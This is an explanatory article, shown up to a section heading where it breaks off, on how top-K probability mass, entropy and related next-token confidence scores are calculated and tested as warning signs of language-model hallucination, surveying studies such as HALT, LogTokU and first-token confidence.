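# Top-K probability mass as a warning sign of hallucination during text generation, and its link to delayed commitment

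## How does a language model choose its next token, and what counts as a hallucination?

Top-K probability mass is the total probability that a language model assigns to its K most likely next words, where K might be 10 or 40. Researchers study it as a possible warning sign of hallucination, which is fluent text that is false or unsupported by the model's input, because a model that spreads its probability thinly over many candidates may be about to guess. In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) studied models that describe images and found that hallucinated words gather their probability later in the model's computation than truthful ones do, a pattern they describe as delayed commitment.

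### From text to probabilities

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Different models split text differently. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining model internals to non-experts, notes that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and computes a raw score, called a logit, for how well each one would continue the text.

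Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Together they form the next-token distribution, which in a real model has tens of thousands of entries or more.

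Softmax probabilities always sum to one, whatever the model has or hasn't learned, so there is no option for "none of these". Each probability measures how likely a token is to come next, given the patterns the model learned in training. A probability of 0.67 on "Paris" therefore means that "Paris" is a likely continuation of the text. A likely continuation is often also the right answer, but how often is an empirical question.

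A rule then picks one token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so in the toy example the third token would come up about one time in eleven. Nucleus sampling draws only from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, and beam search keeps several partial continuations going and compares them.

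Top-K sampling is another variant, and its name is easily confused with top-K mass. As Noarov, Mallick and colleagues describe it in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models*, the decoder keeps the K largest probabilities, rescales them to sum to one, and samples from those. With K = 2 in the toy example, the third token drops out and the other two go from 0.67 and 0.24 to 0.73 and 0.27. Top-K mass is the sum of the K largest probabilities before rescaling, here 0.91, and one can measure it whether the decoder samples or chooses greedily. Rescaling removes this information, since the remaining probabilities then sum to one whatever their original total. Top-K mass also describes the distribution rather than the token chosen from it, and a sampler can draw an unlikely token even from a sharply concentrated distribution.

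Once the rule has picked a token, the program appends it to the input and runs the model again for the next one. This loop makes the model autoregressive. Lincroft and colleagues point out that each run produces one token using only the trained weights and the text so far. An invented name in the second sentence therefore becomes part of the input for the third, just like the text the user typed. Such errors also seem harder to repair than to introduce, which is one reason to want an early warning. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, cites experiments by Akarlar in which inserting a hallucinated state corrupted the continuation far more often than the reverse repair restored it.

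### Layers and the logit lens

The models in question are transformers, networks that build up a prediction through a stack of layers. Each input token starts as a long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the state after layer ℓ as the state before it plus two contributions:

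hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attentionₗ + MLPₗ

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part transforms the vector at its own position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state by an output matrix, often called the unembedding matrix, to produce the list of logits. Models that take images also compute logits this way. In the systems Fazli and colleagues studied, a vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors placed before the text, and the layers process the whole sequence.

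Normally only the final state meets the output matrix. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies the matrix to an intermediate state as well:

pₗ = softmax(W hₗ)

where W is the output matrix. The result is a full next-token distribution for layer ℓ, roughly the prediction the model would make if it stopped there. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give the exact sense of "stopped": the lens sets the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. Their formula also rescales hₗ with the model's final normalisation step before the multiplication, a step that Fazli and colleagues leave out of theirs.

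In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model is given a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and at layer 20 the lens applied to the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example that shows more clearly how predictions change with depth. A twelve-layer model is given the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. The lens may show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6, then rising to first place only at the end. Early layers typically give diffuse or odd-looking distributions, and later ones narrow towards the final output. The lens is an approximation, because intermediate states may not be in the format the output matrix requires, and it works badly on some models.

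### Two senses of one word

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any passage that the source document does not support, even if the passage is true. As models came to answer questions without a source document, people extended the term to false statements about the world.

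Hallucinations take two forms. Some are false claims about the world, as when a model says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Others are claims that a given source doesn't support. For example, a model may summarise an article reporting that a company missed analysts' expectations by writing that the company exceeded them. The source can also be an image, and a caption contains a hallucination if it mentions a handbag that isn't in the picture. Reviews such as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) define both forms together as content that is factually incorrect or not grounded in the context.

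An answer can be a hallucination when judged against a source text and still be correct about the world. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. This reply contradicts the passage but is true. A signal that detects one form of hallucination won't necessarily detect the other, and the captioning results of Fazli and colleagues concern only whether the image supports the text.

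Many experiments use a cruder definition than either form and simply count wrong answers. Usually, a model answers quiz questions that have short reference answers, and an automatic rule labels any answer that doesn't match the reference a "hallucination". The count therefore includes arithmetic slips and misread questions as well as invented facts. Some benchmarks are stricter. *HalluScore* (2026) limits the term to unsupported real-world facts and misreadings of the question, classifies other incorrect output as plain error, and does not penalise cautious answers.

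The automatic rules also make mistakes. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules that well-known detection papers have used. Several rely on ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with the reference. Some papers count an answer as correct if it scores above 0.5 and another if it scores above 0.3, so an answer scoring 0.4 is a hallucination in some papers and correct in another. To see how much this matters, the researchers had a person label 900 answers, from three models on 300 questions, for factual correctness. A second person labelled a third of them, and the two agreed well, at 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

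Automatic labels did much worse when they treated everything absent from the reference as a hallucination. Of 300 answers from Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4, acting as judge with an instruction of that kind, rejected 144 that the human annotator had accepted. These were nearly all the correct answers, and agreement with the annotator fell to 0.02. Agreement rose to 0.62 when the instruction was to look for contradictions and false claims instead. Much of the error came from rejecting correct answers that added a true detail, such as a date or a place, missing from the short reference. Labels based on word overlap tended to make the opposite error and accept false answers. Much of the published evidence on warning signals relies on automatic labels like these, so a small difference between two signals may be partly due to the labelling rule.

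### Entropy and AUROC

Entropy is the most common measure of how spread out a distribution is. It is the sum, over all tokens, of each probability times the logarithm of its inverse:

H = Σᵢ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

If four tokens have probability 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If one token has 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, it is about 0.24 bits. High entropy and low top-K mass both indicate a flat distribution, and they usually occur together. But entropy depends on the probability of every token in the vocabulary, while top-K mass ignores how probability is distributed within the top K or outside it, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

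To test such a number as a warning sign, researchers collect labeled cases and check whether the hallucinated ones get higher risk scores. The standard summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked hallucinated case gets a higher risk score than a randomly picked sound one. Suppose two hallucinated answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a sound one, and the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For top-K mass, low values are the warning sign, so one minus the mass can serve as the risk score.

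*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers from the model Llama-3.3-70B. A classifier trained on the model's internal states reached an AUC of 0.90, where AUC is the share of pairs, each with one hallucinated and one correct item, in which the hallucinated item gets the higher risk score. Semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, reached 0.71, so it ranked about 29 in 100 pairs in the wrong order.

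### What "online" requires

A warning during generation must come before the model outputs the token, or at the same time. In Itkin's formal statement of this condition, the detector at step t may use only what it has observed up to step t. It cannot use the rest of the sentence or the correct answer. This rules out several good methods. Some fact-checking pipelines need a finished text, which they split into claims before searching for evidence on each. Semantic entropy, in its usual form, needs several complete answers to the same question.

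Top-K mass passes the test because it is available as soon as softmax has run, before any rule has picked a token. The layer-by-layer version also passes, but it tracks the tokens that rank highest at the last layer, so it can be computed only after the state has gone through every layer. Fazli and colleagues' decoder therefore runs the model once, as a probe pass, to get the score, adjusts the computation if the score is low, and runs the model again to choose the token. The decoder also needs access to the model's internal states, which companies that offer a model only through an interface do not normally provide.

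An online detector can still be slow to raise an alarm, and AUROC over all tokens does not measure this delay. Itkin therefore counted the tokens between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. The detectors used 33 features of the text and the model's probabilities, so the results are not specific to top-K mass. With false alarms held to about one per hundred sound tokens, the best detectors caught the start of under a third of hallucinations, reacting within 11 to 13 tokens when they did. Hallucinated passages in that data averaged about 11 tokens, so even a successful alarm tended to come when the passage was about to end or already over.

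## How is top-K probability mass calculated, and what does it measure?

To find the top-K mass at one step of generation, sort the next-token distribution from the most probable token to the least and add the first K entries:

M = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K

Top-K probability mass, M, is the sum of the K largest next-token probabilities, p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K, ranked from largest to smallest. The remaining probability, 1 − M, is the tail. If a sampler drew many times from the whole distribution, the share of draws that were among the K most likely tokens would be about M. Fazli and colleagues use a layer-wise version, which is a different quantity.

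### Three distributions and six scores

Top-K mass is one of several ways to reduce a distribution to a single number, and they can disagree about which step is risky. Take K = 5 and suppose that the five largest probabilities at three different steps are:

- A: 0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01
- B: 0.22, 0.20, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19
- C: 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02

In A, one token is far more likely than the rest, and in B, five tokens are almost equally likely. In C, one token is modestly more likely than the others, and half of the probability lies outside the top five. No token outside the top five can have a probability above 0.02, the fifth-largest value, so that half must be spread over at least 25 tokens.

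The top-5 mass is 0.99 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.50 for C. This separates C from the other two but doesn't distinguish A from B, even though the model at step B is choosing almost evenly among five tokens.

The simplest alternative is the top-1 probability, p₁, which is 0.90, 0.22 and 0.30. Another is the gap between the first two candidates, p₁ − p₂, which is 0.86, 0.02 and 0.20. Both separate A from B easily, but they ignore every candidate after the first or second. Potraghloo et al. (2025), in *Top-H Decoding*, criticize min-p sampling on similar grounds, because it judges the model's confidence by its top token alone.

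The full entropy also depends on the tail, so the five listed values only narrow it to a range. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the entropy is 0.7 to 0.8 bits for A and 2.4 to 2.5 bits for B. For C, it ranges from 4.2 bits, if the tail covers just 25 tokens, to 9.6 bits, if the tail is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. So by entropy, C is the least certain of the three, followed by B.

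First-token confidence gives a different order. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, calculate it at the first token of the answer proper, skipping spaces, punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:". They take the K largest probabilities, divide each by M so that they sum to one, compute the entropy H of the result, and rescale it:

first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

The score is 0 when the K candidates are equally probable and 1 when a single token has all the probability. The formula works at any step, including those in the example. For C, dividing the top five probabilities by their total of 0.50 gives 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. The entropy of these values is 1.16 in natural logarithms and log 5 is 1.61, so the score is 1 − 1.16/1.61 = 0.28. The same steps give 0.74 for A and 0.00 for B. Because the rescaling discards the tail, C would get the same score if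 those five rescaled values were the entire distribution.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the average log-probability of the top k tokens, with the sign reversed:

token confidence = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ, summed over j = 1 to k

A higher value means more confidence, even though a negative log-probability usually measures surprise. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that when the top token has nearly all the probability, the runners-up have tiny probabilities, whose negative logarithms are large. The scores are 3.21 for A, 1.62 for B and 2.78 for C. In A, the four runners-up supply over 99% of the total.

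C's score is closer to A's than to B's, partly because the formula, counterintuitively, raises the confidence score when probability moves into the tail. Each probability equals its rescaled share times M, so the score is the average for the rescaled shares plus log(1/M). For C, these parts are 2.09 and 0.69. In the extreme case, a perfectly flat distribution over 50,000 tokens would score 10.8, more than three times A's score. The log(1/M) term is negligible when M is close to 1, as it usually is for k = 20, but it grows at the flattest steps, where a warning would be most useful.

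| Score | A | B | C | Step ranked riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 probability | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.30 | B |
| Gap between first two | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.20 | B |
| Top-5 mass | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | C |
| Full entropy (bits) | 0.7–0.8 | 2.4–2.5 | 4.2–9.6 | C |
| First-token confidence, K = 5 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.28 | B |
| Token confidence (Fu and colleagues), k = 5 | 3.21 | 1.62 | 2.78 | B |

The disagreement over B and C has an exact explanation. Full entropy is the sum of three parts:

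H = h(M) + M × H_top + (1 − M) × H_tail

The first part, h(M), is the entropy of the two-way split between the top K and the tail. H_top is the entropy of the rescaled top K, and H_tail is the entropy of the rescaled tail. Top-K mass determines the first part and the two weights, while first-token confidence depends only on H_top, so a study that finds one measure useful shows little about the other. The formulas also don't show whether B or C is more likely to lead to a false statement, because B's five candidates might be five rival surnames or five ways to begin the same correct sentence.

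### From one step to a whole answer

An answer is generated in many steps, so most methods need a rule for combining the values from each step. The usual text-level measure is perplexity, which uses only the probabilities of the tokens actually written. It is the exponential of their negative average log-probability. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) computes perplexity as a baseline and also averages the top-1 probability across all tokens in an answer.

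Averaging confidence over a long text can hide a short stretch of low confidence. Fu and colleagues therefore average token confidence over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens, and score a chain of mathematical reasoning by its lowest window, its lowest tenth of windows, or its last 2,048 tokens. They use the scores to decide which of many sampled solutions to count in a vote on the final answer. With 512 solutions per problem from the model GPT-OSS-120B, they kept the 10% with the highest confidence over the last 2,048 tokens. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 97.0% to 99.9%, but lowered it on the HMMT 2025 competition from 92.9% to 88.9%.

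The combining rule can also change what a score measures. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 chains of reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of 500 mathematics problems. On competition problems, the lowest-window score ranked a correct chain above an incorrect one for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585, while preferring the shorter chain gave 0.715. On grade-school problems, the two methods were about equal, at 0.625 and 0.636. After Mallappa statistically removed the effect of length, the lowest-window score fell to 0.486 on competition problems and 0.520 on grade-school problems, both close to chance. The plain average also fell to about chance.

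Much of this comes from taking a minimum. Confidence drifts slowly up and down as a chain proceeds, so a longer chain is more likely to reach a low value at some point. Within individual chains on the competition problems, extending the measured stretch from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the minimum by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of each chain, which keeps every value but breaks up the slow drift, the drop shrank to 0.15. The experiment covers only one small model and wrong answers in mathematics, but any detector that scores a long text by its worst moment has the same problem, so its baselines need to include text length.

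### What K does

At K = 1, top-K mass is simply the top-1 probability. At the other end, when K equals the size of the vocabulary, it is always 1. In between, it approaches 1 quickly. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, measured how much probability the leading tokens hold in twelve language models:

| K | Range of top-K mass across the twelve models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% |
| 5 | 88–98% |
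| 10 | 93–99% |
| 15 | 94–99% |
| 20 | 95–99.7% |

With K = 20, the mass at the output can vary very little at an ordinary step. A low value is still informative, since a step like C would stand out, but competition among two or three candidates doesn't lower the mass. With a small K, the mass reflects more of that competition, but it also falls more often when the choice is only between harmless synonyms.

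The lower-ranked candidates still carry useful information. Shapiro and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect hallucinations from the sequence of top-K log-probabilities across a response. Its macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to hallucinated and sound responses, rose from 0.593 at K = 1 to 0.635 at K = 5 and 0.670 at K = 20. But the network receives each log-probability separately, so the improvement shows that how probability is spread across the top 20 candidates is useful, not that their total probability is.

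K also affects the rescaled scores. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, first-token confidence is 0.57 with K = 5 but 0.85 with K = 100, because log K in the denominator grows while the entropy stays the same. A threshold chosen at one K therefore does not carry over to another. Gabriel and Wang fixed K at 100 and list the lack of tests at other values among their limitations. Fazli and colleagues used K = 40 and found that their result held for K from 20 to 80, but they measured mass inside the model's layers, where distributions at early layers may put very little probability on the final candidates.

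### Temperature

Many systems let the user set a temperature, T, which divides every logit before softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. The order of the tokens stays the same, so greedy decoding produces the same text at any temperature, but all six scores change. Setting T = 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results. For step C, this raises the top-5 mass from 0.50 to at least 0.91 and first-token confidence from 0.28 to 0.69, even though the model's weights and input are unchanged and its top-ranked token is exactly as likely to be right as before.

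Temperature affects where to set thresholds, but it can also reorder the steps, which can change AUROC because AUROC depends on the order of the cases. Suppose C's tail consists of 25 tokens at 0.02 and B's of one token at 0.01. At T = 1, C has the higher top-1 probability, 0.30 against 0.22. At T = 2, C's long tail gains so much probability that its top token drops to 0.11, below B's at 0.20. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a similar effect in small classifiers, where dividing the logits by about 15 changed how well the softmax margin separated right predictions from wrong ones. Comparisons between studies are safe only if both computed their scores at the same temperature, preferably from the unscaled logits.

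Engineers sometimes use temperature scaling, which means choosing a temperature that makes probabilities match observed accuracy. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) notes that this can improve calibration on data like the training data but does not address missing knowledge. An unfamiliar input may still produce a confident output, and applying the same temperature to every input does not reveal which inputs are unfamiliar.

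### When only 20 candidates are available

Anyone who runs an open model can read the whole probability distribution at each step. A company's API typically returns the log probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, if it returns any. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) described a limit of five tokens per step. A limit of 20 later became common, and LangChain, a software library, documents a setting for Google's models that accepts values from 1 to 20.

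The 20 highest log-probabilities are enough to calculate top-K mass exactly for any K up to 20, by exponentiating the K highest values and adding them. They also give exact values for the top-1 probability, the gap, and Fu and colleagues' score with k = 20. First-token confidence can be calculated from them with K = 20 but not K = 100.

Full entropy can't be calculated from the top 20 probabilities alone, but the three-part formula gives an upper limit on the missing part. The top 20 determine everything in the formula except H_tail, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of remaining tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a top-20 mass of 0.997, the missing part is at most 0.05 bits. With a mass of 0.95, it could be as much as 0.78 bits, which is more than the whole entropy of some confident steps. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that entropy over the top 20 closely approximates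 full entropy, which is reasonable for typical steps but much less so for a step like C.

Some current models don't provide log-probabilities at all. GPT-6 and later OpenAI models support neither log-probabilities nor a temperature setting, according to AI SDK's *OpenAI*, a documentation page for developers. Users of such models can only estimate the distribution. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests generating several times and counting how often each next token appears, but this loses the main advantage of these scores, which is that they need almost no extra computation. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead trains a second, open model to imitate the closed one and uses the second model's logits. How well those logits reflect the original model depends on how closely the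 second model imitates it.

### Does softmax discard the evidence?

All six scores depend only on probabilities. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that this is a basic flaw, because softmax preserves the differences between logits but loses their absolute level. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. They take the absolute level to reflect how much evidence the model accumulated in training. In their example, a model trained on three instances of a question, with the answers a, b and c, could give the same probabilities as a model trained on 3,000 instances whose answers fall into the same three groups, even though the second model has far more evidence.

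Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits as amounts of evidence, α₁ to α_K, and measures lack of knowledge as

K / Σ(αₖ + 1)

For logits of 20 and 18, this quantity is 2/40, or 0.05. For 30 and 28, it is 2/60, or 0.033, so the second case counts as better supported. LogTokU multiplies this quantity by a second one, similar to entropy, that measures how evenly the evidence is divided, and treats a token as unreliable only if the product is high. A step with several strong candidates can therefore count as reliable, because the model may have good evidence for more than one answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.80 with six Llama models. It beat the best competing method for each model by 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points. The competing methods included token probability and entropy.

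*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions that a model answers several times. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers agree in meaning, even if they all repeat the same mistake, and in some datasets nearly half of such unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic Energy instead averages the raw logits of the written tokens. Among the unanimous cases, it reached AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.67 on two question sets with two models, a real but weak signal, while semantic entropy scores 0.5 on such cases. Semantic entropy was the only baseline, so the result doesn't show that logits were needed, since an ordinary token probability would also have varied among those cases.

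The overall level of the logits is hard to read as evidence because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is computed from those probabilities, so it does not change either. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) derives this invariance formally. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a study of instability in language-model reasoning, treats the overall level as unidentifiable and subtracts it before comparing logits.

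The LogTokU paper anticipates the objection by rewriting cross-entropy as a sum of terms, some of which restrain the size of the logits, and concludes that training controls their level. The algebra is correct, but adding the same constant to every logit still leaves the total unchanged, because the changes in the individual terms cancel. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect all the logits to be higher when an answer is well supported.

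In practice, the general level of a model's logits could still be higher on familiar material. The logits all come from shared weights, so training that raises the right token's logit on that material may raise the others too. The TruthfulQA comparison can't isolate this effect, because LogTokU's score also includes the entropy-like factor. A direct test would subtract the average logit at each step and recompute the score. The adjusted logits contain no information beyond the full set of probabilities, so if the score kept its advantage, the absolute level could not have been the source.

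## Do hallucinations begin with flatter next-token distributions?

Short factual questions offer the simplest test, because the answer begins at a known position and can be checked against a reference answer. Gabriel and Wang asked three models with seven or eight billion parameters 1,000 questions from each of two public datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. A larger model judged each answer against the reference. PopQA includes many questions about obscure people and works, and the models answered only 19% to 27% of its questions correctly, compared with 52% to 64% for TriviaQA. Gabriel and Wang then measured how well first-token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

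Their main comparison was with semantic agreement, which requires generating about eleven times as much text. The model answers each question ten more times at a temperature of 0.7, and a second model groups the answers by meaning. The score is the share of the ten new answers that mean the same as the original.

| Questions | Model | AUROC, first-token confidence | AUROC, semantic agreement | Significant difference? |
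|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | No |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | Yes |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | Yes |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | No |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | No |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | Yes |
| Mean | | 0.820 | 0.793 | |

First-token confidence had the higher AUROC in all six cases, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, so Gabriel and Wang conclude that it matches semantic agreement rather than beating it. That is still notable because first-token confidence requires no extra computation once the model has generated the first token. The two scores also contain much of the same information. Their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone.

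Part of the advantage may come from precision. With ten samples, semantic agreement can take only eleven values, so many right answers tie with wrong ones, and each tie counts as half in the AUROC. One of the study's simpler baselines, with a mean AUROC of 0.752, has the same limitation. It counts how many of the ten samples begin with the same word as the original answer, which is roughly a ten-draw estimate of how likely the model is to start that way. Reading that probability directly from the distribution avoids the sampling noise.

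Answer length explains little of the result on PopQA, where the correlation between length and confidence almost disappeared once Gabriel and Wang controlled for correctness. On TriviaQA, a correlation of about −0.18 remained for two of the models. The study's larger limitation is that it did not test top-K mass or plain top-1 probability, so it shows that the first distribution carries a useful signal but not which property is responsible.

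### Top-K mass at the first token

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) come closest to directly testing top-K mass at the output. They average the n largest probabilities at the first token of the answer. This average is the top-n mass divided by n, so for any fixed n both rank answers in the same order. With Llama-3-8B on Mintaka, a collection of factual questions written by crowdworkers, the average correlated with correctness more strongly than the top-1 probability did, and the correlation peaked around n = 15.

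Top-15 mass varies little at ordinary steps, so the correlation suggests that the first token of an answer differs from those steps, and that the probability outside the top 15 tokens carries some information there. But the correlation comes from one model and one set of questions.

The score detected hallucinations only moderately well at best. Seo and colleagues chose n, between 1 and 30, using training questions and then tested the average on new ones. Its AUROC was 0.65 on Mintaka, 0.71 on ParaRel (factual prompts), and 0.75 on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). On a fourth set, Explain, it was 0.49, no better than guessing.

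Prompts in Explain request a description of a named subject, as in "Please give me an explanation about 'Breaking Dawn'". In 84.5% of cases, the most likely first token was part of the subject's name. The model can easily copy a name from the prompt even if it has no information about the subject, so the first distribution reveals little about the claims that follow. When Seo and colleagues told the model to answer in one word, its top candidate for *Breaking Dawn* was "Tw", the beginning of "Twilight", the series the book belongs to. The one-word instruction raised the AUROC to 0.63 on Explain and 0.72 on Mintaka. A first-token score therefore depends heavily on whether the first token begins the answer.

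In the same study, Seo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, using only an encoding of the question from a separate model with 22.7 million parameters. The classifier had no access to Llama's probabilities or internal states, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.67 on Mintaka and 0.83 on ParaRel, because some topics and question types are harder than others. This is a problem for the whole literature, because a detector can score well on such data by recognizing hard kinds of question, without detecting anything about the particular answer.

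They argue that a single confidence number is less open to this shortcut than a classifier trained on a model's internal states, because one number can hold little information about the topic. A test on ParaRel supports them. When the test questions came from subject areas absent from the training data, the internal-state classifier's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70, while that of the one-word confidence score rose from 0.69 to 0.73. However, the AUROC of the ordinary-prompt score also fell, from 0.71 to 0.60. First distributions may also be flatter on average for harder kinds of question, so some of the AUROC that Gabriel and Wang found could reflect the type of question. Their study has no question-only baseline to show how much.

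### Scoring a whole response

Longer responses contain hundreds of distributions, most of them at steps where the choice of token doesn't affect factual accuracy. HALT, the small neural network that Shapiro and colleagues trained on top-K log-probabilities, learns which patterns indicate hallucination. At each step, its input is these log-probabilities and five summary features, such as the entropy of the rescaled top 20 and the rank of the token actually written, but not the text itself. The network is recurrent, meaning that it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward, and it reads in both directions. It then pools the 15% of steps with the strongest internal response and produces one probability that the response contains a hallucination.

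Shapiro and colleagues trained HALT on about 60,000 labeled responses and tested it on ten kinds of task, including summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. Their broad definition of hallucination includes reasoning errors, such as counting a carrot as a fruit. HALT scored a macro-F1 of 0.670, compared with 0.640 for Lettuce, a detector about 30 times larger that reads the text. A similar text classifier trained on HALT's training data scored 0.619. Always giving the same verdict scores 0.327, and guessing randomly in proportion to class frequency scores 0.507.

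Simple averages of the same information did about as badly as always giving the same verdict. The mean entropy of the rescaled top 20 scored 0.329 and perplexity scored 0.340. The best classifier that used only summary statistics for the whole response reached 0.430. HALT's advantage depends on having the values in sequence, which suggests that where the flat steps occur, and what surrounds them, matters more than how flat the distributions are on average. Length does not explain HALT's advantage well, since it gave an AUROC of 0.56 on the test set, compared with 0.72 for HALT.

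HALT cannot give a warning during generation, because it reads the finished response. A version that read only from left to right scored 0.600 instead of 0.670. This gives some idea of how much performance drops without looking ahead, though that version also classified the response only after the last token. HALT also has to be trained separately for each model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the detector trained on Llama's probabilities to those from a Qwen model, its score dropped to 0.540.

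In the main tests, the responses came from many sources, and Shapiro and colleagues ran the finished texts through Llama-3.1-8B to record its distribution at each step. Where Llama's distribution was flat, the model that wrote the text may have had a sharper one. The signal also appeared in smaller tests on Llama's own responses, but its strength varied greatly by task. The AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD (questions about short passages), 0.65 on CoQA (conversational questions) and 0.59 on XSUM (news summaries).

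### Which token carries the signal?

Averages may fail because only a few tokens in a hallucination have flat distributions. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which annotators marked each passage that the source material did not support. They recomputed the logits for four of the models that wrote the responses, three Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B, and grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position within the marked passage. Each model had between 1,395 and 1,953 marked passages, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

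For the first token of a passage, entropy separated hallucinated from sound tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. Most hallucinated tokens therefore come from distributions similar to those behind sound text. A response-level average mixes one or two informative values with many uninformative ones. Shapiro and colleagues found that mean top-20 entropy had an AUROC of only 0.37 on the same collection, so hallucinated responses usually had lower average entropy than sound ones, perhaps because the collection mixes tasks whose texts differ in predictability.

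The fall after the first token occurs because each distribution depends on everything already written, including any errors. Seo and colleagues give an extreme example in which Llama-3-8B, when asked to explain Obama, produces "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone". The tokens of "Harry Potter" have probabilities near zero because they have nothing to do with the question. From "Philosopher" onwards, the probabilities are close to their maximum because the rest of a famous title is easy to predict once it has begun. These high probabilities correctly predict the text but don't measure whether the answer is true. In the same study, the correlation between average probability and correctness weakened as the average included more tokens.

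The AUROC of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy detects falsehood. The first token of a hallucinated passage usually begins a name, a number or a new claim, while the sound tokens in the comparison include many punctuation marks, word endings and other highly predictable tokens. True claims also tend to begin with flatter distributions than those predictable tokens have. Snel and Oh compared sound tokens at different positions in a response, but not the first tokens of correct names and numbers, which would be the fairest comparison. They also report that the AUROC for first tokens varied widely between responses.

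### How quickly the signal fades

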